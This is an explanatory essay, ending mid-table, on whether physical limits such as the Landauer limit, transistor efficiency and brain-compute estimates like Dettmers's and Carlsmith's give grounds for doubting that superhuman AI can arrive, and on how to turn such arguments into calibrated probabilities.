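# Physical and algorithmic limits as grounds for doubting superhuman AI, and how to weigh them against forecasting records

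## What the question asks and how an argument from limits works

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, though many of the largest AI organizations aim to build human-level systems within the next decade. Many of the reasons people give for thinking superhuman AI is impossible or a long way off concern scarcity. Computers can become only so fast and efficient, chip factories and power stations take years to build, some problems may have no practical algorithm, and each advance may require more research than the last. An *argument from limits* starts from limits like these and concludes that superhuman AI is impossible or distant because it needs more resources than physics, engineering or algorithms can supply.

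Anyone putting a probability on that conclusion first has to specify how capable the system must be and whether the claim concerns all time or a particular year.

### Superhuman AI and its near relations

Writers on AI use overlapping terms for very different levels of ability. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is human-level AI, a much lower bar than superhuman AI, since the median human can't do research mathematics or heart surgery.

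They set a far higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which has to beat large groups of experts at virtually everything. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and expect an ASI to do better in a tenth of the time. Superhuman AI falls between their two terms, since it has to beat the best individuals in each field but not the whole field at once. A limit that ruled out ASI in this sense might therefore not rule out superhuman AI.

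Other definitions are similar. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reserves "superintelligence" for an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is stricter than exceeding it. The "full AGI" described in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building such systems, comes closest to superhuman AI, since it performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.

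The definition of transformative AGI adds a limit on cost. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) take their definition from the rules of an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy: AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They read "human cost" as under $25 an hour, require deployment at scale, and count physical work, so their forecast depends on cheap robots as well as capable software. They point out that an expensive superhuman AGI would fail this test. Conversely, a cheap system that did nearly every job about as well as an ordinary worker would be transformative without being superhuman. The two events can therefore have different probabilities, so the well-known low forecasts of transformative AGI are not forecasts of superhuman AI, though some people quote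 them that way.

AI that is superhuman in one field has existed for decades. A scheme by Morris and colleagues, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, rates systems separately on performance and generality. The scheme places no general system at its top performance level, better than 100% of humans, but it does place narrow systems there: the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero (which taught itself several board games) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins).

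### How the definitions fit the systems of late 2026

The best current systems are somewhat hard to place in these categories. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

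An expert guided the model through months of repeated work on the proof, so it is not a clear example of a machine outperforming mathematicians unaided. The 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October may be a better example. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to coverage summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on ordinary paid work, using 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, 3D design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An agent (a model that can operate a computer over many steps) receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects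 that pass. In October 2025 the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. The best rate had reached 15.8% by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's newest model scored 41.3%, according to the company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the other leading models on that page scored about 21% or less.

A score of 41% is well short of superhuman, because the definition requires a model to do better than the best expert, and this one fell below the standard of one paid freelancer on nearly six projects in ten. Even a perfect score would not settle whether a model is superhuman, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to show. Staff at the research group Epoch AI ran a similar test on their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch*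 (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

The gaps are not where a human would expect them. When the Center for AI Safety sorted projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models it tested succeeded no less often on the longer ones. They could not transcribe music, but they finished some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. By the definition above, the systems of late 2026 are superhuman in some fields but are not superhuman AI. They are also improving quickly. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months probably reflects better tools around the models and larger budgets per project, but the rise is still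 a reason not to treat today's failures as limits.

### Three claims that people run together

"Superhuman AI can't happen" may mean any of the following:

- **Impossibility:** no machine of any kind, at any date, could be superhuman.
- **Impossibility with present technology:** silicon chips, or the present way of training AI models, cannot get there, though something else might.
- **Lateness:** superhuman AI will not arrive by some stated date.

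If superhuman AI is impossible, then present methods will not produce it and it will not arrive by any given date. Neither of these weaker claims implies that it is impossible. A proof that present methods fail would give little reason to doubt arrival by 2060 without a reason to think that methods will not change by then, and a good case against arrival by 2035 is compatible with near-certainty that it will arrive by 2100.

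The claims also need different evidence. The claim that superhuman AI is impossible needs a law of physics or a mathematical theorem that applies to every possible machine. The claim that present technology can't produce it needs facts about a class of designs. The claim that it will arrive late needs a forecast of investment, engineering and research, and nobody has theorems about those. People go wrong when they assume that evidence which is certain for one claim makes another equally certain. For example, the minimum energy of computation is a real and permanent limit, but it is a reason to doubt superhuman AI by 2040 only if it will be constraining computers by then.

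Careful pessimists usually say which claim they are making. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. They agree that AGI is possible and even likely in the long run, so they are arguing only that it will come late.

### Requirement and supply

Whatever resource it concerns, an argument from limits has the same skeleton:

1. Superhuman AI requires at least an amount *R* of some resource.
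2. By date *T*, at most an amount *S* of that resource will be available.
3. *R* is greater than *S*.
4. Therefore superhuman AI will not exist by *T*.

The resource is most often computation, but it may also be energy, data, money or ideas. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs done per second. The quantities are so large and uncertain that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The argument for impossibility has the same form, but it drops the date and lets *S* stand for the most that physics could ever provide.

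The logic is valid, so whether the argument succeeds depends on its premises. It needs a lower bound on the requirement ("at least") and an upper bound on the supply ("at most"), and it is easy to get the direction wrong. Suppose that simulating a brain neuron by neuron would certainly produce human-level intelligence. The computation needed for that simulation is then an *upper* bound on the requirement for human-level AI, because another method may need less. A lower bound has to hold for every method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

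Genewein and colleagues list several fundamental limits that would constrain any intelligence, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and the difficulty of certain classes of mathematical problem. They conclude that these limits don't easily settle whether a given concrete capability is possible. For instance, the results about hard problems often describe the worst case, and approximate methods frequently do far better in practice.

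The supply of effective compute is also growing. Effective compute is raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a program that needs a third of the operations for the same result counts as a tripling of the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together these give growth of roughly 11-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that pace, a hundredfold shortfall closes in two years. An argument from limits therefore has to explain why and when the growth will stop, as well as measure today's gap. It also has to count better software exactly once, either as a larger supply or as a smaller requirement. Arguments that compare raw operations under today's algorithms with raw operations on future chips leave out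 software improvements.

In practice people rarely have bounds. They have estimates, and estimates support only a probability. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Write *r* and *s* for the best guesses of the requirement and the supply, both in orders of magnitude, and σ<sub>r</sub> and σ<sub>s</sub> for the standard deviations of the two guesses. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that supply covers the requirement is

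P = Φ( (*s* − *r*) / √(σ<sub>r</sub>² + σ<sub>s</sub>²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a requirement of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP and a supply of 10<sup>28</sup>, invented figures with a hundredfold shortfall. If both were exact, the chance would be zero. Give the requirement an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude and the supply an uncertainty of one, and the chance is 19%. To push it below 1% with the same uncertainties, the best guesses would have to lie more than five orders of magnitude apart, and to push it below one in a thousand, about seven.

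This figure is a ceiling on the probability of superhuman AI, since having enough computation does not guarantee that anyone knows how to build one. Still, the ceiling is often higher than the verbal argument suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a step of this form in their forecast. They expect computers to remain far less cost-efficient than the brain, but they are so unsure how much computation is required that they still give the step a 16% probability.

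A forecaster who wants to give a much lower probability has to meet a demanding standard of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls things 1% likely, about one in a hundred of them happens. Anyone who says 1% because of an argument from limits is assuming that arguments of that quality lead to a wrong conclusion no more than about one time in a hundred.

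### What the human brain proves

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, so human-level intelligence is physically possible within those limits. Applying an impossibility argument to the brain is therefore a quick way to test it. If the argument's premises would also rule out human beings, at least one of them is false.

The brain's existence proves less than people sometimes claim. The brain is not a digital computer, so extending the proof to computers requires assuming that they can reproduce whatever the brain does that matters. Genewein and colleagues describe the general form of this assumption, that a computer can simulate any physical process, as widely accepted but not entirely undisputed; the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics no computer can simulate. The 20-watt figure also leaves out the hundreds of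 millions of years evolution took to find the design and the decades of learning that turn an infant into an expert. Finally, the brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible but gives no evidence about when machines might reach it.

No brain demonstrates intelligence above the human level, so whether AI could reach it is a separate question. A system that matched the best experts in every field would already exceed any one person, yet it would need no single ability that some human brain has not already produced. Surpassing those experts would take more, and Genewein and colleagues point to advantages that digital systems have over brains and that grow with more computation: they can think faster, hold more in working memory, copy themselves exactly and pool what each copy learns. Power is not obviously an obstacle either, since a one-gigawatt data center draws as much as 50 million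 brains. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

That seems right, but it is an argument from plausibility, not a second existence proof. Speed and numbers do not automatically produce insight, and a thousand copies of a competent mathematician may never equal one great one. Still, a ceiling at the human level would be a strange coincidence. The brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food people could gather and hunt, and no known law of physics makes the human level a maximum. Machines have already surpassed it in chess and protein structure prediction. It remains an open question whether one system can do so in virtually all fields at once, and the brain's existence does not settle it.

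## How much computation physics allows

Anyone who argues that superhuman AI is impossible for lack of computation needs a figure for the most computation physics allows. Such figures are usually based on energy, because every computer turns energy into heat and physics sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing a bit, a very common step in computing.

### The price of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the price in 1961. Take a memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and reset it to 0. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has one afterwards, so its entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature *T*, that gain takes an amount of heat

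E ≥ *kT* ln 2.

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 K, a warm room, it is 1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> erasures. Experiments have come close to this limit. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) cites one in which Bérut and colleagues erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic particle held by laser light. Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to cancel the saving.

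Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. Someone who knows only that a sum came to 4 can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. To convert erasures into FLOP, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one. This erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps, giving a ceiling of roughly 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule. The energy per erasure comes from physics, but the figure of ten erasures is a guess about circuits. Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a range that works out to 8 to 24 erasures for 8-bit numbers.

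Forethought put the efficiency of early-2025 chips at about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. The current figure is much the same. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, rates a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin processors at 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule. (The figure is 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> with 4-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> with 16-bit ones.) The gap between Rubin's 8-bit efficiency and the Landauer limit is therefore a factor of four or five million, about 6.6 orders of magnitude. The gap is somewhat wider in practice because real programs don't reach these peak rates.

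Takahashi assumes the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and concludes that no physical law prevents a mass-market device from matching that rate. At 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule, the device would draw a third of a milliwatt.

### Why transistors stop well short of the limit

A conventional chip stores a bit as electric charge. To change the bit, it charges a small capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* and later discharges it to ground, which wastes about ½*CV*<sup>2</sup> each time. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) puts this switching energy about six orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. Engineers can reduce it by lowering the voltage, but thermal noise and current leakage limit how far. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), noise would corrupt a bit held by a barrier near the Landauer energy, and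 storing one reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times as much. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current chips.) At very low voltages, transistors also leak so much current that lowering the voltage no longer saves energy.

Moving data takes more energy than processing it. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10<sup>-15</sup> joules), while sending one bit across the chip takes 600 and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory therefore uses as much energy as about 500 operations on it. Smaller transistors help little, because a wire's capacitance depends mostly on its length, and the capacitance per unit length has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimeter since at least 2007.

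All this energy ends up as heat, which the cooling system has to remove. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, dissipates 700 watts from 814 square millimeters of silicon, or about 86 watts per square centimeter. Stacking chips closer together shortens the wires, but designers then have to remove even more heat from the same space. The Rubin racks already depend on liquid cooling, with coolant that arrives at 45 °C (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

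Spreading the chips out makes cooling easier but lengthens the signal paths. At the H100's clock rate, light travels only 16 centimeters per cycle. Takahashi applies the same point to whole AI systems, since one spread over a large area can't respond as a unit faster than signals can cross it. The delay is modest by human standards. Light would take about 70 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, and Takahashi puts the brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds.

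Ho and colleagues combined the main costs into an estimate of how efficient conventional transistors could ever become. They split the energy of one FLOP into a part for transistors and a part for wires:

E = (*Q* × *N*) + (*c* × *L* × *W* × *V*<sup>2</sup>).

They then gave each quantity a range of values that an extremely well-optimized chip might reach, using 4-bit arithmetic because it is the cheapest.

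| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Q*, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> to 10<sup>-18</sup> J | earlier estimates of reliable switching |
| *N*, switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | a 300-transistor multiplier, with low or high overhead |
| *c*, wire capacitance per meter | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> F | today's value, and one ten times better |
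| *L*, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | about five times the spacing of future transistors |
| *W*, wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | one wire per switch |
| *V*, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | leakage at the low end, an industry roadmap at the high end |

Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit figure of 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits and divided the mean by 16. This leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is large, and their summary gives a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

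The estimate of 207 is only precise enough to support "about two orders of magnitude." By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is about 9 times as efficient as its 16-bit arithmetic, not 16 times. Measured from Rubin, the remaining room for improvement is about 180-fold in 16-bit arithmetic and 340-fold in 4-bit. This comparison is also loose, because the Rubin figures cover a whole data center and the H100 figure covers only a chip.

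The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that pace, a 207-fold gain takes about 16 years, so conventional chips would reach their limit around 2038, counting from the H100's release in 2022. The wider range puts the date between 2034 and 2043. Conventional chips would then stop getting more efficient, but people could still write better software and build more data centers.

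The limit also allows enormous training runs. A year-long run on chips at the estimated limit, using as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. Ho and colleagues put that at roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. With 1% of that energy, the run could still perform about 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP. To argue from the energy efficiency of transistors that superhuman AI is impossible, someone would have to show that it needs more computation than that, whatever the algorithm.

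### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase any. It could keep every intermediate result, though these would soon fill its memory. Landauer dropped the idea for that reason, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

In 1973 Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, found a better method. The machine runs a computation forward, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backward, which returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its blank state. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) notes that Bennett's conversion works for an arbitrary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Landauer's argument therefore implies no minimum heat per operation, and a reversible computer could in principle exceed 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per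 joule by any factor.

"In principle" here, though, means with unlimited time and memory. Reversible chips save energy by changing voltages gradually, so that most of the charge flows back into the power supply. Thornton gives the loss from charging a capacitance *C* through a resistance *R* over a time *t* as (*RC*/*t*)*CV*<sup>2</sup>, so doubling the charging time halves the loss. But real transistors also leak current the whole time, so beyond some point slowing down wastes more energy than it saves.

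Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, analyzed how limited memory affects the energy savings from reversible computing. They model a long computation as a line of steps on a machine that can store only *S* intermediate states at once. If the machine never erases anything and must finish with only the answer in memory, it can advance at most 2<sup>*S*−1</sup> steps. Each extra stored state doubles this limit but nearly triples the number of operations, because the machine has to keep recomputing and clearing earlier steps. At any finite speed, those operations also use energy.

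The schedule that uses the least energy is often a block of reversible steps followed by one erasure. If a machine has room for eight stored states and an erasure takes five times as much energy as a reversible step, the best block is seven steps long. It uses about 2.6 units of energy per step of progress, compared with 6 for a machine that erases after every step. If an erasure takes less energy than a reversible step, the machine should erase every time. The energy that reversible computing can save therefore depends on how far engineers can reduce the energy used by a reversible step, and physics sets no lower limit on that.

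The engineering objections are serious. Thornton lists several:

- The chip needs a power supply that ramps up and down in several phases, and if the supply itself is inefficient the saving is lost.
- Most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices.
- Designers have few automated tools and do much of the layout by hand.

Thornton doubts that the approach will suit general-purpose processors but thinks it could work for repetitive calculations. AI is a promising case, since its arithmetic is repetitive and easy to divide among many chips. An operator could run twice as many chips at half the speed and do the same work with less energy.

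At recent prices, this would cost far more than it saved. Ho and colleagues found that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Buying a second one to halve the electricity bill would have cost $30,000 and saved $1,500. The comparison could change, because the chip's price included a large markup over its manufacturing cost. Still, the comparison helps explain why industry has been slow to adopt the idea.

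Reversible logic could save energy long before ordinary chips approach the Landauer limit, because it avoids erasing bits. Thornton points out that when an ordinary chip erases a bit, it can't recover the charge and loses the full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer minimum. Sandia's *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* also presents reversible computing as the way to keep improving efficiency once conventional gains slow down.

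Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing tested Ice River, which its researchers describe as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers energy. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. An outside engineer expected the technology to take a long time to enter wide use. A 30% saving is less than a fifth of one order of magnitude, so a forecaster shouldn't count on reversible computing when predicting any date in the next decade. Reversible computing matters more to the claim that superhuman AI is permanently impossible, because it means that the Landauer limit is not a ceiling on computation as such.

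### Bounds from quantum mechanics and gravity

Some limits would hold even for a computer that never erased anything. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy *E* above its lowest state can pass through at most 4*E*/*h* distinct states a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. That is about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> a second for each joule of this energy, which the computer contains but doesn't use up. Hans Bremermann had reached a similar limit in the 1960s, about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for each kilogram. Under Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound on storage, a sphere with a radius of 10 centimeters and a mass of one kilogram can hold at most about 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits.

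Seth Lloyd used such limits in 2000 to describe the fastest possible one-kilogram computer, which would perform about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. It would have to convert its entire mass into energy, equivalent to about 20 megatons of TNT, and still compute in an orderly way. It would be more than 29 orders of magnitude faster than the 100-megawatt Rubin site, although one of Lloyd's operations is much simpler than a FLOP. No serious estimate of the computation needed for superhuman AI comes anywhere near these bounds.

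### Adding up the headroom

Forethought's note estimates how far effective compute could grow in total by adding up the gains from better software, better chips and more chips. It leaves aside regulation and other human constraints. Forethought calls it a rough research note, and some parts are much more solid than others.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
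| Software | about 12 | guesses about learning efficiency |
| Chips, present technology | about 2 | the engineering estimate by Ho and colleagues |
| Chips, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 in all | physics for the cost of an erasure, a guess for erasures per FLOP, and no known design |
| Chip production, energy captured on Earth | about 5 | physics for the sunlight, a guess for AI's share |
| Chip production, all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | physics for the Sun's output, and no known engineering |

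Software and chips together account for 18 orders of magnitude. Adding production on Earth brings the total to 23, and adding the rest of the Sun's output brings it to 32.

Software is the largest single source of possible gains on Earth, and the least certain. Forethought compares an estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning, about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, with 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP for training GPT-6, which it extrapolated from earlier models before GPT-6 existed. If each operation were equally useful in both, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Forethought then adds 4 to 10 more, arguing that people study for only a small part of their lives, that their learning material could be better, and that evolution probably didn't find the best algorithm. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. This estimate isn't a physical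 limit, and it depends heavily on the starting point. By the same reasoning, a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have only two orders of magnitude to gain before it matched a person.

The estimate for production on Earth multiplies two factors. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and it supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. The second factor is the energy that solar power on Earth could supply, about 3,000 times as much as the economy now captures. That figure is based on available sunlight and doesn't account for the difficulty of covering much of the planet in solar panels.

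Waste heat might be the first limit to matter. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the Earth's limited capacity to shed heat will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. Their equations include a maximum safe rate of heat release, but they never give it a value, so their essay can't show when AI would reach the limit. A rough calculation suggests that the limit is further off than they think. Humanity uses energy at about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, while the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight. If energy use rose a hundredfold and none of it came from sunlight, the extra heat would be a little over 1% of what the Sun already supplies. That would warm the planet by nearly 1 °C before any feedbacks, which would be a serious harm. Solar and wind power would add less heat because, as Zhu and Zhu agree, they mostly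 redirect heat that was arriving anyway.

A much more pessimistic estimate still leaves room for 10 orders of magnitude of growth. It halves the software figure to 6 orders of magnitude, allows 2 for hardware that keeps to present transistor technology, and adds 2 for a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity with no new power stations. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, this would last a decade. Shortages of chips, power or money may well slow growth sooner, but those depend on conditions in particular years and industries. Physical limits alone are very little reason for a forecaster to lower the probability of superhuman AI arriving by the mid-2030s.

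### Thermodynamic limits on intelligence itself

Several recent papers try to link the Landauer limit directly to intelligence. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) measure learning as the bits of information about its environment that a system newly stores. They show that, under standard assumptions, the system can't gain more than 1/(*kT* ln 2) bits for each joule it turns into heat. At room temperature that is the familiar 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule.

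The bound holds for a system that repeatedly reuses its memory. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that it fails if someone supplies blank memory from outside and doesn't count the energy spent preparing it. The bound also doesn't cover what the system can do with its knowledge, and they say that a high score does not guarantee success at any goal.

The bound is extremely loose for systems of any realistic size. A model with ten trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. Under the bound, learning all of them must give off at least about half a microjoule of heat.

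In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive the minimum power needed for a given level of intelligence, which would come much closer to supporting an argument from limits. Perrier scores intelligence as weighted performance on a set of tasks and assumes that the score can be at most α times the number of irreversible operations. The Landauer limit then gives a minimum power proportional to the score divided by α. But α represents how much useful intelligence each operation yields, and the theory does not establish how large it can be. A better algorithm has a higher α and needs less power for the same score. Perrier also acknowledges that the link between intelligence and irreversible operations is an assumption, and that it is unclear how generally it holds.

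*Information Physics of Intelligence* similarly equates each step of inference with the erasure of a bit. This gives a minimum energy per step for a machine that does erase a bit at each step, although Bennett's method shows that a machine need not. All these results assign an energy requirement to learning or reasoning. At the Landauer rate that requirement is tiny, and none of the results implies a maximum level of intelligence.

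## How much computation human-level intelligence needs

Physics allows so much computation that a shortage could rule out superhuman AI only if the requirement were enormous. Nobody can calculate the requirement from first principles. Most estimates are based on how many operations per second a computer would need to match the human brain, and they range from about 10<sup>12</sup> to more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

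These figures cover only the computation needed to run a finished human-level AI. Superhuman AI may need more. Training a system takes further computation, often far more than running it for a day or a year.

### Dettmers's estimate

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers wrote a blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, that gave one of the highest estimates. He was replying to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computers to match the brain's processing power by about 2020 and human-level AI to follow by about 2030. Kurzweil had estimated that power by multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the firing rate. Dettmers thought this left out most of what a neuron does.

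A neuron receives signals at thousands of junctions called synapses, most of them on branching fibers called dendrites. If the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron fires and sends a pulse to other neurons. Dendrites also produce pulses of their own, and experiments in 2013 had shown that these pulses are important for processing information, so a branch can do some of the work before anything reaches the body of the cell. Dettmers therefore modeled each neuron as a small neural network of the kind used to recognize images. The calculation was:

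8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | neurons in an adult brain |
| 200 | updates per second, from an assumed average firing rate |
| 10,000 × 5 | synapses on a typical neuron, times five recent time steps |
| 5 × 50 × 5 | five branches on each of 50 dendrites, times five recent time steps |

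Dettmers chose five time steps based on findings from psychology that people take 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognize an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video. Dettmers called the total a lower bound because it left out learning, gene regulation, signaling by proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

To turn this into a date, Dettmers started with the fastest supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2, which reached 0.58 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on a benchmark chosen to resemble practical work. That left a gap of about 21 doublings. Computers would close it by 2037 if performance doubled every year, by 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, the average pace of the previous 60 years, and by 2078 if it doubled every three years, the pace at which network connections were improving. Dettmers labelled the first date "Moore's law", although that term usually means a doubling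 every two years, which would give 2057. Dettmers thought a date after 2080 more realistic and concluded that a technological singularity, in which superhuman AI rapidly transforms the world, was unlikely this century.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Critics of the post have objected to two of its multiplications. The first multiplies 10,000 synapses by 250 branches, which implies a separate operation for every possible pair, or 2.5 million per neuron. But each synapse sits on one branch and has little direct effect on the others. A program could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the 250 totals, which takes about 10,250 operations, or about 240 times fewer.

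The second is the treatment of time. The two fives multiply to 25, as if the computer had to combine every recent state of a synapse with every recent state of a branch. Simulations normally store the current state of each part and update it at each step, so the stored state already includes the effects of earlier signals. This removes most of the factor of 25. Most synapses are also idle at any given step, and skipping them cuts the computation by at least another factor of ten. Together, the corrections reduce the estimate by a factor of more than 50,000.

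Dividing Dettmers's figure by 50,000 gives about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, but this is not a better estimate of the brain's computation. The objection shows only that the formula overcounts within Dettmers's own model of a neuron, and that model could still be too simple or too complicated.

Energy use provides a separate check on the figure of 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows the brain to erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second with its 20 watts. If each operation erases ten bits, that rate of operations would need about 60% more energy than the brain uses for everything. The true excess would be larger because the brain also uses energy for other things. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the share that goes to communication at about 95%. If only the other 5% were available for erasures, the operations would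 need about 30 times the available energy.

The check isn't conclusive, because the limit doesn't apply to reversible computation, which avoids erasing bits. But nothing suggests that neurons compute reversibly, so the brain very probably doesn't perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations of this kind each second.

Dettmers's figure could still be right as the computation needed to *simulate* a brain on a digital computer. The limit would then apply to the computer's power supply rather than the brain's, so there would be no contradiction. A simulation can take far more operations than the thing it simulates. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of the V100, an AI chip with about 20 billion transistors that switch about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count each switch as one operation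 and get 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10<sup>14</sup>, so that count would be 200,000 times too high.

### Carlsmith's range of estimates

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. He gave the results in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

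| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
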